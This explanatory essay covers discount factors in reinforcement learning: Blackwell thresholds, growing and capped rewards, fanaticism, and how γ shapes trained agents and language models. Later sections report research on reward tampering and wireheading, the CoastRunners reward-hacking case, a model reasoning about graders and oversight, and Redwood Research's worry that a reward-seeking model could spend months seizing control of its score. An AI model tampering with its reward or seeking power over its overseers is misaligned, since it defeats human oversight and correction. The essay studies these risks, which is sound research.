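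The fork with 10 and 200 has only one crossing, at γ = 0.473, so that is its Blackwell discount factor. For any choice between r now and R after T steps, with R larger than r, solving the break-even equation for γ gives a factor of (r/R)^(1/T). Raising the larger reward from 200 to 2,000 lowers the factor to 0.27.

Larger problems can have many crossings. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the range of discount factors as divided into a finite number of segments, each with its own best policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that even with only two policies, the best choice can switch between them as many times as one likes, at any chosen values of γ. Their construction gives one action a single reward and the other a carefully chosen sequence of rewards.

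The Blackwell discount factor can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that, with 30 states, amounts to a coin-tossing game. The agent can do nothing and receive 0, or take a reward of −1 to start a series of tosses. Any tail sends it back to the start, but 29 heads in a row take it to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. An attempt succeeds about once in 537 million times, so playing is worthwhile only if the permanent rewards are worth about 537 million, which requires an effective horizon of about 537 million steps. Each additional state doubles the required horizon, although no reward is larger than 1 in absolute value.

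For a finite collection of problems that are sure to end, a single γ below 1 can be high enough to make an agent maximize total undiscounted reward. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats each reasoning problem as such a task and takes the largest of the problems' Blackwell discount factors. But no γ below 1 is high enough for every possible set of rewards. With γ = 0.99, for example, an agent offered 0.995 now or 1 at the next step takes the 0.995.

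### Long problems with few rewards

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, studies what this means for a designer who wants a patient agent. In his main example, the agent can stay where it is and receive a small reward ε at every step, or walk H steps, receiving nothing on the way, to a place where it receives 1 at every step. Both options end in a constant reward that continues forever, so the factor 1/(1−γ) cancels, and staying is better exactly when ε > γ^H.

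If ε is 0.01 and the better place is 100 steps away, the agent walks whenever γ is above 0.955, an effective horizon of about 22 steps. If the better place is 1,000 steps away, γ must be above 0.9954, an effective horizon of about 218 steps. In both cases an effective horizon of less than a quarter of the distance is enough, because the stake ratio is 100.

A designer who knows the distance and both rewards can calculate a sufficient γ. Denis proves that knowing only two of these three quantities isn't enough, because for any γ the designer picks, some problem consistent with those two will keep the agent at the small reward. For example, with γ = 0.99 and rewards of 0.01 and 1, the agent stays at the small reward if the large one is 459 or more steps away. Similarly, a designer who wants the agent to stay at the small reward can't guarantee it by choosing a γ above 0 unless the stakes are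 also limited.

Denis calls any γ below a problem's Blackwell discount factor myopic. By this definition, γ = 0.99 is myopic when the better place is 1,000 steps away, even though γ = 0.5 is not myopic at the fork with 10 and 200. The label depends on the problem as well as on γ, so it does not show that an agent ignores the future.

OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and the boat drove in circles collecting points without finishing the race. OpenAI attributed this to a badly chosen reward function, but Denis argues that one can also attribute it to a γ that was too low. His explanation requires that, at a higher γ, finishing would have given a larger discounted return than circling, and he gives no calculation to show that it would.

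For an ideal agent the break-even point is exact, but a learning algorithm may choose wrongly near it. Denis found this in a small experiment on a problem like his main example. With γ = 0.84724541, less than a ten-billionth above the threshold, the trained agent stayed at the small reward in all five runs. With γ = 0.85, it learned to go to the large reward in all five, after nearly four times as much experience. The two policies differed in value by only about 0.0005 in the first set of runs and 0.0025 in the second. The algorithm's guarantee allowed errors of up to 0.05 and 0.1 respectively, so it did not rule out the wrong policy in either set.

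## When rewards can grow without limit and when they have a ceiling

So far the distant reward has had a fixed size, but many payoffs grow while the agent waits. Savings earn interest, a forest adds timber, and a machine that earns reward for each paperclip it makes could spend its first years building factories. This growth offsets discounting, so γ limits how long the agent will wait only if discounting shrinks the payoff's value faster than growth increases it.

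### When waiting pays

Suppose the agent can collect a reward only once, at a time of its choosing. Each step of waiting multiplies the reward's weight by γ, so waiting one more step is worthwhile only if the reward grows by a factor of more than 1/γ during that step. With γ = 0.99, the reward must grow by more than about 1.01% per step. With γ = 0.9 it must grow by more than about 11.1%, and with γ = 0.5 it must more than double.

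If the reward multiplies by the same factor G at every step, waiting t steps multiplies its discounted value by (γG)^t. With γ = 0.99 and growth of 2% per step, γG is 1.0098. Over 1,000 steps, the reward grows about 400 million-fold, far more than the 23,164-fold needed to break even, and its discounted value grows about 17,000-fold. With growth of 0.5% per step, γG is 0.99495. The reward still grows 147-fold in 1,000 steps, but its discounted value falls to 0.6% of the original, so the agent collects at once. Under constant growth, the agent either collects at once or always gains by waiting another step, and the switch occurs at growth of about 1.01% per step.

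If a reward's percentage growth rate falls toward zero, as it does when the reward after t steps is t^k, there is a best time to collect it. The discounted value γ^t·t^k is largest at t = k/(−ln γ). The steadily growing reward from Tannira and Bettencourt is the case k = 1. For cubic growth and γ = 0.99, the best time is after 298.5 steps, when the discount weight γ^t has fallen to 5%. Every k has a best time, but no single time limit is long enough for all of them, because the wait is proportional to k. With k = 30, the agent waits ten times as long as with k = 3.

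Some rewards grow faster than any exponential, so their discounted value eventually grows without limit for every γ above 0. Suppose the reward after t steps is t factorial (1 × 2 × 3 × … × t) and γ is 0.01. Step t multiplies the discounted value by 0.01t, so the value shrinks for the first 99 steps and grows after step 100. From step 269 on, it exceeds 1, the reward available at the start.

| Reward for collecting after t steps | When an agent with γ = 0.99 collects |
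|---|---|
| Constant | At once |
| 1.005^t | At once |
| t | After 99.5 steps |
| t³ | After 298.5 steps |
| 1.02^t, up to a limit of 1,000 | After 349 steps |
| 1.02^t, up to a limit of 1 million | After 698 steps |
| 1.02^t, with no limit | Never |

How long an agent waits depends on how fast its reward grows, which may be much slower than the growth of the resource behind it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a standard family of utility functions in economics, with a parameter θ for risk aversion. At θ = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, which has no upper limit but rises very slowly. At θ = 2, it is 1 minus 1/consumption, which never reaches 1. Suppose a resource starts at 1 and grows by 2% per step, and an agent with γ = 0.99 can consume it once. If the agent's reward is the amount consumed, it never consumes. If its reward is the logarithm of the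 amount, it consumes after 99 or 100 steps, and with θ = 2 it consumes after about 55.

### Endless postponement

When γG stays above 1 forever, no optimal policy exists. Collecting one step later is always better, but never collecting is worth 0, which is less than collecting at any step. An agent that waits whenever one more step would increase the discounted reward therefore waits forever and receives nothing.

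Hutter describes the same trap for an agent that does not discount, under the motto "Immortal agents are lazy". The agent can collect once, and receives (k−1)/k if it does so at step k, so the possible rewards are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. An agent that lives for m steps does best to collect at step m. As m grows without limit, so does the best step, and an agent that lives forever never collects, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

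With discounting, Hutter's example does have a best step. At γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie for best, because after that the reward grows by less than the 1.01% per step needed to offset discounting. But if each reward is multiplied by γ^(−k), where k is the step number, the discounted values are again 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, with no best step. None of these values exceeds 1, so a finite bound on the return doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

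In practice, the reward eventually stops growing, and the agent waits until then to collect it. If the reward starts at 1 and grows by 2% per step up to a limit of 1,000, an agent with γ = 0.99 collects after 349 steps, or about three and a half effective horizons. Faster growth shortens the wait, to 73 steps at 10% per step. A higher limit lengthens the wait only logarithmically.

### The condition that keeps the return finite

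The theory of decision processes with unbounded rewards contains a general version of the rule that γG must be below 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits it to work by Wessels in 1977 and later by Bertsekas. Assign to every state a number w of at least 1, which measures how large rewards can be there. Two things must hold. The reward in a state is never larger than c times w, for some constant c, and whatever the agent does, the expected value of w at the next step is at most κ times its present value. The condition is then

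γκ < 1

The expected reward t steps from now is at most c·κ^t·w, and the agent weights it by γ^t, so it adds at most c·w·(γκ)^t to the total. If γκ < 1, the sum over all future steps is at most c·w/(1−γκ), which is finite.

So rewards may grow as long as discounting outpaces their growth, but the horizon gets longer because the bound shrinks as if the discount factor were γκ. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 1.005, that product is 0.99495. The total is then at most about 198 times c·w instead of 100 times, and all but 1% of it falls within 910 steps instead of 459. With κ = 1.01, the product is 0.9999 and the effective horizon of the bound is 10,000 steps. Calculating a horizon of 100 steps from γ alone assumes that rewards don't grow.

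*Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) applies the condition to two opposing players whose discount factor varies from state to state. The growth factor must then be below 1 divided by the largest discount factor in any state, so a single state with a high discount factor lowers the limit for all of them. An optimal policy also requires a best action at each step, which always exists when the number of choices is finite. *Dynamic Optimal Choice When Rewards are Unbounded Below* (2019) relaxes the usual assumptions to allow rewards that fall without limit, and proves that an optimal policy still exists.

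Economists met the same problem when they asked how much a growing economy should save. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Boyd solved a classic version of that question in 1990 with a bound of exactly this form. In the utility functions that Growiec and Prettner use, if θ is below 1 and consumption grows at a rate g, utility eventually grows at the rate (1−θ)g. The discounted total is then finite only if the discount rate ρ is larger than (1−θ)g. At θ = 0.5 and consumption growth of 20% a year, utility grows at 10% a year, so a discount rate of 5% would make the total infinite. Growiec and Prettner avoid this by considering only θ of 1 or more.

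Population growth can have the same effect. In a version of the model that adds up the utility of everyone alive, population growth at rate n reduces the discount rate from ρ to ρ − n. A planner who discounts at 1% a year and expects 1% annual population growth therefore has an effective discount rate of zero.

### What a ceiling guarantees

If every reward lies between 0 and M, we can say exactly how short-sighted a given γ makes the agent, once we choose δ, the smallest difference in immediate reward that matters.

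The strictest kind of short-sighted agent never gives up δ now, whatever it could gain later. The hardest test for it is a choice between δ now with nothing afterwards, and nothing now with M at every later step. The future rewards are worth γM + γ²M + … = γM/(1−γ). The agent takes the δ if

δ > γM/(1−γ), or equivalently γ < δ/(M+δ)

No other choice within the same limits offers more in return for δ, so below this value of γ the guarantee holds in every environment whose rewards stay between 0 and M. Above it, the guarantee fails at least in the environment just described.

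This guarantee requires γ to be below one half when M = δ, as in a task whose only rewards are 0 and 1, and below about 0.001 when M = 1,000δ. Since M can't be smaller than the difference between two rewards, a γ above one half never gives the guarantee. The usual settings of 0.9 and 0.99 are far above that limit.

The condition is conservative because it allows for the worst environment. At the fork where the agent chooses between 10 now and 200 after four steps, M = 200 and δ = 10 give a threshold discount factor of 0.048, but the agent begins to wait only at 0.473. A designer who knows the environment can rely on 0.473, while one who knows only the range of the rewards has to use 0.048.

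A weaker guarantee is available at any γ below 1. By the truncation bound, rewards from step T onward are worth at most γ^T·M/(1−γ). They cannot outweigh δ now once

T ≥ ln(M/(δ(1−γ)))/(−ln γ)

For γ = 0.99 and M = δ, this is 459 steps. If M is a million times δ, it is 1,833 steps, only about four times as many.

| M divided by δ | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22 | 459 | 6,905 |
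| 1,000 | 11 | 88 | 1,146 | 13,809 |
| 1 million | 21 | 153 | 1,833 | 20,713 |

Unlike the effective horizon, these are real limits. But they apply only to choices with at least δ at stake now, and setting the rewards doesn't set δ. Suppose the only rewards are 0 and 1 and γ is 0.4, which is below one half. One action has a 50% chance of earning 1 immediately and another has a 49.9% chance. The difference in expected reward is 0.001, not 1. The agent will give up that difference for a reward of 1 at every step, even if those rewards start eight steps from now. If the difference is one in a million, the rewards can start 15 steps from now, and if there is an exact tie, they can start arbitrarily far in the future.

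The guarantee therefore fails when rewards depend on chance. To restore it, the designer needs a lower limit on the differences between expected rewards that holds across every choice the agent will face. This is possible in a small puzzle with known odds but hard elsewhere.

### Chichilnisky's dictatorship of the present

In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, Chichilnisky (1996) draws a stronger-sounding conclusion from the same bound. She considers how to rank infinite streams of utility, with one number for each generation and no number above 1. She calls some ways of ranking them a "dictatorship of the present" and proves that ranking by any discounted sum is one.

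Under her formal definition, a ranking method is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks a stream A above a stream B, there is some generation N after which the utilities in both streams can be replaced with any others and A will still rank higher. This must hold however bad the replacements are for A and however good they are for B.

For discounted sums, it is easy to calculate the date after which nothing can reverse the ranking of A and B. By the truncation bound, changing both continuations after the first K steps can change the gap between A and B by at most 2γ^K/(1−γ), so the date is the first K for which this bound is less than the original gap. With γ = 0.99, that is step 528 for a gap of 1, step 1,215 for a gap of 0.001, and step 1,902 for a gap of a millionth.

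So the date depends on the pair, and no single date works for all pairs. If A and B are identical except that A has an extra 1 at step 5,000, only that step determines the ranking. Chichilnisky's formal definition allows for this by writing N as a function of the two streams. Her looser verbal version describes a method that disregards all generations "from some generation on". A discounted sum rises when any generation is better off, as both papers note elsewhere. But the short proof in *Sustainable development* (Chichilnisky 2010) no longer mentions the pair, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that a discounted sum ignores everything after some fixed date.

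The theorem also needs the ceiling, according to a footnote in the 1996 paper. Without one, B's continuation after any date could contain a reward large enough to overcome the discount and reverse the ranking. Chichilnisky defends the ceiling with the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that unbounded utilities lead to paradoxes.

One of her illustrations overstates the power of discounting. At 5% a year, she writes, the whole world's output 200 years from now has a present value of a few hundred thousand dollars, about the price of an apartment. But discounting at 5% for 200 years divides a value by about 17,000. An output of $30 trillion, roughly the mid-1990s level, would have a present value of $1.7 billion. If output also grows by 3% a year, the present value is about $640 billion.

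Another of her examples holds up better. An economy depends on a forest, and unless it makes a sacrifice in each of the first few periods, the trees will eventually die out and utility will be zero from then on. She shows that for any discount factor, if the collapse is far enough away, the discounted optimum is to let the forest die. Suppose γ = 0.99, the sacrifice is 0.1 in each of ten periods, and the living forest is worth 1 per period. The planner saves the forest only if it would otherwise die within 462 periods.

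Chichilnisky's remedy adds a second term to the discounted sum that depends only on how the stream behaves in the very long run. A planner who gives that term enough weight saves the forest, however far in the future the stakes lie.

### Tiny chances of enormous rewards

When a large reward is unlikely rather than distant, discounting turns into a problem that philosophers discuss as fanaticism. Fanaticism is the view that for any modest good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that a gamble on it at that probability is better than the guaranteed good. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, asks whether a guaranteed modest good is better or worse than a tiny probability of an arbitrarily large one. In an example from an online *Summary* of the paper, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund physics research that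 has a minute chance of creating an astronomical number of happy lives. If the number of lives is large enough, the research has the higher expected value.

Uncertainty reduces a prize's value in the same way as delay, but the break-even ratio for a prize with probability p is 1/p instead of γ^(−T). At γ = 0.99, a delay of 1,000 steps reduces a prize's value as much as a one in 23,164 chance of receiving it. The required ratio is finite in both cases, so a large enough prize wins unless a ceiling keeps prizes below that size.

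Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell a story in which a prize grows as its probability shrinks, much as a reward can grow with delay while discounting shrinks its weight. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with probability 0.999, then for one that is good for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by 10 and the probability by 0.999, which multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but works with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

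An agent that waits for a reward growing at 2% per step is in a similar position to the ticket holder if γ represents a 1% risk that the agent won't survive each step. After 1,000 steps, the expected reward is about 17,000 times its initial value, but the agent has a one in 23,164 chance of surviving to collect the reward. If γ is a pure discount, the agent does survive to collect, so its patience is less obviously foolish than the ticket holder's.

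An ideal agent maximises expected discounted reward, so even a tiny chance of unlimited growth can be enough to make it wait. Suppose it can take a reward of 1 now, but believes that if it leaves the reward alone, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the reward will grow by 2% per step without limit, and that otherwise the reward will disappear. With γ = 0.99, a plan to wait 2,125 steps has an expected return above 1, and longer waits are worth more. To keep such an agent from waiting, γG, the discount factor times the growth factor per step, must be below 1 in every environment to which the agent assigns any probability, not just in the one it is in.

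Beckstead and Thomas show that the alternatives are also unattractive. They call a theory reckless if a large enough prize can always make up for a tiny chance of winning it, and timid if it sometimes rejects a slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize. Any theory that is neither must rank some A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. A theory based on expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. In that case, for any probability p, however small, some prize is worth more than 1/p times the sure thing, so a chance p of winning it has a higher expected value than the sure thing.

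An upper limit on utility therefore avoids the problem, and it can change decisions enormously. Growiec and Prettner calculate what risk of immediate human extinction a planner should accept in exchange for an economy run by advanced AI that grows at 20% a year instead of 1.75%. With a discount rate of 1% and logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, the planner should accept a 59% risk. The acceptable risk falls to about 7 in a million if θ = 2, which gives utility a ceiling. Initial consumption then already provides more than 99.99% of the greatest possible utility, so faster growth can add almost nothing.

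A ceiling causes problems when rewards are close to it. An agent whose reward for saving lives stops rising at 1,000 lives prefers saving 1,000 for certain to a 99.9% chance of saving a trillion, because it values the first option at 1,000 lives and the second at 999. Beckstead and Thomas add an argument that doesn't depend on a sharp cut-off. It starts with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Each step multiplies the number saved by ten in 99% of the winning cases and saves one fewer life in the other 1%, which looks like a clear improvement. After 1,000 steps, the result is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives. A timid theory may have to rank this no higher than the original gamble, even though every step looked like an improvement.

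A ceiling can also make choices depend on things they do not affect. If utility measures all the good in the universe and is already near its limit because things went well in distant galaxies, ending extreme poverty on Earth adds almost nothing. Wilkinson makes the same objection using events in ancient Egypt. A reinforcement-learning agent partly avoids this problem because its return is a sum of separate rewards, and those it has already received do not affect its next choice. But if each reward measures the total good in the world up to a ceiling, the same problem arises at every step.

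Another proposal is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas consider the usual form of this proposal unworkable, because any outcome can be divided into versions so specific that each falls below the threshold. The equivalent for delay is to ignore rewards after a certain step. This avoids the problem, because describing a reward in more detail doesn't change when it arrives. A *Summary* of the philosopher Christian Tarsney's work reports a middle position, in which a rational agent may have no settled preference between the sure thing and the gamble.

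None of these papers is about discount factors, and fanaticism may be the right view of what is valuable. But a ceiling on rewards is useful to a designer who wants a short-sighted agent, because it makes the agent refuse bargains that look excellent to anyone whose rewards have no ceiling.

### Whether a ceiling holds when the agent can change its reward

All these guarantees take M as given. If a designer never intends to give a reward above 1, the ceiling is 1 only if the agent cannot get more another way, such as by altering the sensor or the program that produces the reward.

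Altering the reward does not by itself break the guarantees, because they already allow for the maximum reward at every step. In the grid world of Aslanides, the self-modification tile gave the agent the maximum reward forever, so the reward stayed within the ceiling. The designer needs to know the largest number the agent could ever receive as a reward. If the reward is a 32-bit floating-point number, the maximum is about 3.4 × 10^38. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the delay beyond which nothing can outweigh δ rises from 459 steps to 9,287. At γ = 0.5, it rises from 1 step to 129. Strict short-sightedness would require a γ below about 3 × 10^(−39).

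If the agent can also replace the format in which the reward is stored, the reward has no fixed maximum. Growiec and Prettner mention a future AI that modifies itself to "achieve unbounded rewards", a form of wireheading. They treat this as one way such a system might stop working and do not examine whether it is possible.

Whether an ideal agent has reason to remove a ceiling on its rewards depends on whether the ceiling is part of its objective. The agent compares plans by the objective it has now. If that objective counts every reward above M as M, removing the ceiling gains nothing, so the agent has no reason to do it. But if the objective is to maximise the reward signal that arrives, and the ceiling is equipment that trims the signal beforehand, the agent can get more reward by removing the equipment.

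Even if the ceiling M holds, an agent whose ordinary rewards are well below it can still gain by tampering. Suppose the agent normally receives 1 per step and could raise this permanently to a ceiling of 10. With γ = 0.99, it would give up a reward of 1 now to do so, even if the increase started 676 steps later. If the ceiling were 1.01, it would not give up 1, because a permanent increase of 0.01 per step that starts later is worth less than 1 now. It would still give up 0.001 for that increase if it started within 687 steps.

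## What a discount factor in training does to the trained agent

An ideal agent with γ = 0.99 gives up a reward of 1 now for any reward above 23,164 a thousand steps later. An agent trained with γ = 0.99 may not behave this way, because the discount factor appears only in the formula that adjusts the policy after each batch of experience, and the agent never observes it. The trained agent can be more short-sighted than γ implies if it never learned about a distant reward, or more far-sighted if it picked up an aim that the formula does not contain.

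In some tasks, an agent could not learn a particular γ from experience, even in principle. In a deterministic maze with a single reward, the shortest route is best at every γ between 0 and 1, so successful training with γ = 0.5 and with γ = 0.999 produces the same policy. The maze therefore does not determine how either agent would trade a small reward now against a large one later.

### Training with one γ and scoring with another

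Designers usually care about the undiscounted total, such as the final score in a game. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) describes γ in such cases as a setting tuned to get a better score, like the size of the learning steps.

Simulated robots are commonly trained with γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright. A perfect run scores 1,000, but its discounted return at the start is just under 100. The last 900 steps make up 90% of the score but only 37% of the discounted return. The robot still has reason to stay upright in those steps, because its horizon moves forward with it, but at the start it has too little reason to prepare for them.

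In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper with values of γ from 0.9 to 1 and scored it on total reward. The score peaked near γ = 0.99, although in theory it should keep improving as γ rises. At lower values the robot didn't plan far enough ahead, and at higher values learning became unstable.

Their remedy is to train the agent on a substitute reward, chosen so that an agent that discounts will maximise the original undiscounted total. They prove that such a reward exists for every γ above 0, provided it can depend on the time step. The simplest version multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(−t), which cancels the discount exactly. So an agent trained with γ = 0.9 may still be trained to plan for the whole episode, depending on the reward function.

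Li and colleagues give the clearest sign that a learned agent can follow its discount factor. In one of their tasks, a robot has up to 2,000 steps to visit 15 zones, each of which expires after a time. They trained agents with a standard algorithm, PPO, setting γ to 0.99, 0.9975 and 1, and scored them without discounting. Agents trained with lower values of γ did better on this task and two others, even though their training objective differed from the one used for scoring. With γ = 1, the returns varied so much from run to run that they were hard for the algorithm to estimate.

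They then modified PPO to make smaller updates where it predicted highly variable returns. On the expiring zones, this version with γ = 1 clearly beat ordinary PPO with γ = 0.99. A third agent used a hand-designed plan of the task and did not discount. It scored higher than the ordinary agent on total reward, which the designers wanted to maximize, but lower on reward discounted at 0.99, which the ordinary agent was trained to maximize.

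### Rewards that win on paper and lose in training

An agent that learns purely by trial and error must find a reward before it can learn to wait for it. If a reward lies behind 20 two-way choices, random exploration finds it about once in a million episodes, and making the reward a billion times larger does not make it easier to find. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) analyses a milder case, in which reward is concentrated around a target behaviour. Learning is slow there too, because the reward has little influence until the behaviour is already close to the target.

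This obstacle weakens as agents get better at prediction. An agent that can model its environment may anticipate a reward it has never received, and a language model may have been trained on text that describes one.

Even a reward that the agent finds can be hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 24,000 after 1,000 steps. Waiting has a discounted return of 1.036, so an ideal agent waits. But if the ordinary rewards along the way also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 1 at each step, the discounted return has a standard deviation of about 7. A learner that compared average results would have to try each option about 77,000 times before the standard error of the difference fell to 0.036, the advantage of waiting.

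With γ = 1, the noise over 1,000 steps would be larger, about 32, but the advantage of waiting would be 23,999. A low γ therefore makes learning steadier when the important rewards are close, but it makes distant rewards hard to detect.

Designers sometimes also remove large stakes from the training reward. To use the same settings for Atari games with very different scores, DeepMind clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 when training its DQN program. At the fork with 10 now or 200 later, clipping turns both rewards into 1, so the agent takes the nearer one at any γ below 1. Unlike rescaling, clipping limits how much larger one reward can be than another, which shortens the delay over which a large reward can outweigh a smaller, earlier one.

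### Low discount factors in small worlds

A low γ gives better results on some tasks. In one grid task from van Seijen and colleagues, an agent has 12 steps to collect a small object nearby and a large one farther off. With a high γ it goes to the large object first and runs out of time for the small one, while with a low γ it takes the small object on the way and gets both.

In practice, though, low discount factors often failed, and the paper's main experiment was designed to find out why. The agent moves along a chain of 50 states with rewards only at the two ends. Moving left is best in every state at every γ, so the discount factor would not change what an ideal agent does. A learner that kept a separate estimate for each state did well at all values of γ. But when neighbouring states shared estimates, much as they do in a neural network, performance collapsed below a certain γ. The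 more states shared an estimate, the higher that threshold was.

Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that steep discounting hampers learning because the difference in value between a good and a bad action varies so much from state to state, not because it is too small, as was usually thought. When they multiplied all the rewards by 100, which made the differences 100 times larger, performance hardly changed. In a deterministic chain of states, the difference is multiplied by γ for each step away from the reward. Over 40 steps it shrinks by a factor of 1.5 at γ = 0.99, 68 at γ = 0.9, and about a trillion at γ = 0.5. When γ is low, a learner whose errors are similar in size in every state will be accurate enough to tell good actions from bad near the reward, but not far from it.

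They instead learned the logarithms of the values, which puts the differences on a similar scale. The new method learned the chain at every γ they tried. On six Atari games that they used for tuning, DQN did best with γ = 0.99 and the logarithmic version with γ = 0.96, although lowering γ as far as 0.5 and 0.1 still brought no improvement. These algorithms date from 2019, but the result still implies that if an agent with a low γ ignores distant rewards only because its learning algorithm is crude, a better algorithm will make it more far-sighted at the same γ.

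*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* reports newer experiments in which the agent always sees its position and orientation in a grid and can move forward or turn. Samiei, Precup and Masset trained agents with ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1, chosen so that each effective horizon was about double the one before. The learner kept a separate estimate for every state and action, which rules out the sharing problem in the chain. The researchers scored the agents mainly on total reward and averaged the results over five training runs with different random seeds.

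| Task | Rewards | Step limit | Best effective horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 40 items worth 1 each | 5,000 | 16 and 32 steps |
| Goal reaching | A goal worth 40; 40 lava cells at −0.1 each | 2,500 | 32 to 512 steps |
| Four Rooms | A jackpot of 36 that disappears after 2,116 steps; eight items worth 0.5 each | 6,250 | 128 steps, with 32 and 64 close behind |

Even the longest of these horizons is a small part of the episode. In the foraging task, the best horizon rose from 16 to 32 steps when the items were more widely scattered, and also rose when there were fewer items. The ideal and trained agents differ most in the goal-reaching task. An ideal agent walks to the goal at any γ above 0 as long as some route avoids the lava, but the trained agents did worst with γ at 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

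The researchers also built an agent that learns ten sets of estimates, one for each γ, and how much weight to give each set. They trained it on the three tasks in turn, with ten seeds. Its choice of horizon varied a good deal. In Four Rooms, three runs settled on one of the two best discount factors and one on a slightly worse value, while five others favoured values that had done clearly worse on their own. Yet the agent learned to collect the jackpot in all ten runs, including some where an ordinary agent with the same favoured γ had not. Even in a small grid with complete information, γ did not reliably predict whether a trained agent would go for a distant prize.

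### Language models and the end of the episode

Language model developers mostly don't use discounting. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a single reward at the end of the episode as standard practice. The model writes an answer or carries out a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes all the steps that led to a good score more likely. In the usual form of GRPO, a popular algorithm for this, the model attempts the same task several times, and every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt gets the same credit, based on how that attempt scored against the others. This amounts to γ = 1, since the first token of a 50,000-token attempt gets as much credit as the last.

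With γ = 1, training rewards the model for looking ahead all the way to the end of the episode, and episodes are getting longer. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese language model, says that the model's predecessor learned agent tasks partly through outcome supervision, and describes new algorithms for learning from "diverse, long-horizon interactions".

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* discounts the reward for a correct answer so that a language model will reason more briefly. With a factor of 0.9999 per token, for example, a correct answer is worth 0.82 after 2,000 tokens and 0.37 after 10,000. This gives the model a reason to hurry, as a designer would want from an agent in a maze, but if a wrong answer is worth nothing, the model also has reason to keep going for as long as a correct answer takes.

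Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action, so an episode may not match a conversation. One conversation can contain two episodes if a model first does some work and then receives a separate reward for checking it honestly, and several conversations can form one episode if their results feed into a shared reward.

After training there may be no reward at all, so a model that cares about reward on the episode has to act on some belief about what its episode is. Redwood Research considers the content of that belief a key question for how dangerous such a model would be. A model that expects a score as soon as it finishes one small job has little time to do anything drastic first, but one that regards its whole deployment as a single episode could find it worthwhile to spend months gaining control over whatever produces the score.

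Developers may not be able to tell which of these a model believes. OpenAI reports that by the end of one round of training aimed at capabilities, its model in some scenarios reasoned so elaborately about graders and oversight that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training.

### Reward on the episode and return on the action

Redwood Research contrasts a model that seeks reward on the episode with one that seeks return on its current action. Basic reinforcement learning algorithms use that return to decide how strongly to reinforce the action. When the only reward is undiscounted and comes at the end of the episode, every action has the same return, so both models behave identically and training cannot favour either.

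A model that seeks return on a single action can look as far ahead as one with a broader-sounding aim, because the return includes all later rewards in the episode and, with γ = 1, counts them in full. Unlike that model, it inherits whatever γ its training used. If developers train it with γ = 0.99 and give rewards throughout the episode, it values those rewards as the ideal agent does, and the break-even calculations all apply to it.

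Exponential discounting alone does not make such a model's actions at different steps conflict. As Redwood Research points out, leaving control to the next step is consistent with the current step's objective, which is the time consistency that Strotz described. Conflicts can come from other details of training. PPO, for instance, limits how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%, so beyond a certain point a higher return earns no further reinforcement. A model trained this way might value return only up to a ceiling.

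Redwood Research suspects that a model of this kind would be less likely to seize power than one that seeks reward on the episode, because almost no model could take over the world in one action. Redwood does not rely much on this argument, because the model might still cooperate across actions, since if it gained control of the reward in one action, it could easily reward the others. Redwood also finds the motive less plausible when each action is a single token, because a single token allows little calculation.

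### Far-sighted behaviour from learners with γ = 0

None of this guarantees that a model will care only about the period its training reward covers. The forum post *Non-myopia stories* describes a hypothetical AI that collects stamps and receives its reward at the end of each day. Training doesn't reward it for caring about tomorrow's stamps, but penalizes it for caring only if that reduces the number it collects today. "Collect stamps" may also be a simpler goal to learn than "collect stamps until midnight". A reward given today can also depend on someone's forecast of the distant future. If a programmer scores each new software feature by guessing how many users it will eventually attract, the model may learn to make similar forecasts and use them in its planning.

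These are conjectures, but another route has experimental support. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its present reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so an ideal agent cooperates if γ is above 0.5 and defects if it is below. The researchers set γ to 0.

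With an ordinary learning algorithm, the agents almost always learned to defect, as the arithmetic predicts. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner still used γ = 0 in its own updates, which pushed it towards defection, but in large populations the learners often came to cooperate. A steady cooperator earns 0 per step and a steady defector −0.5, so the copying favoured cooperators.

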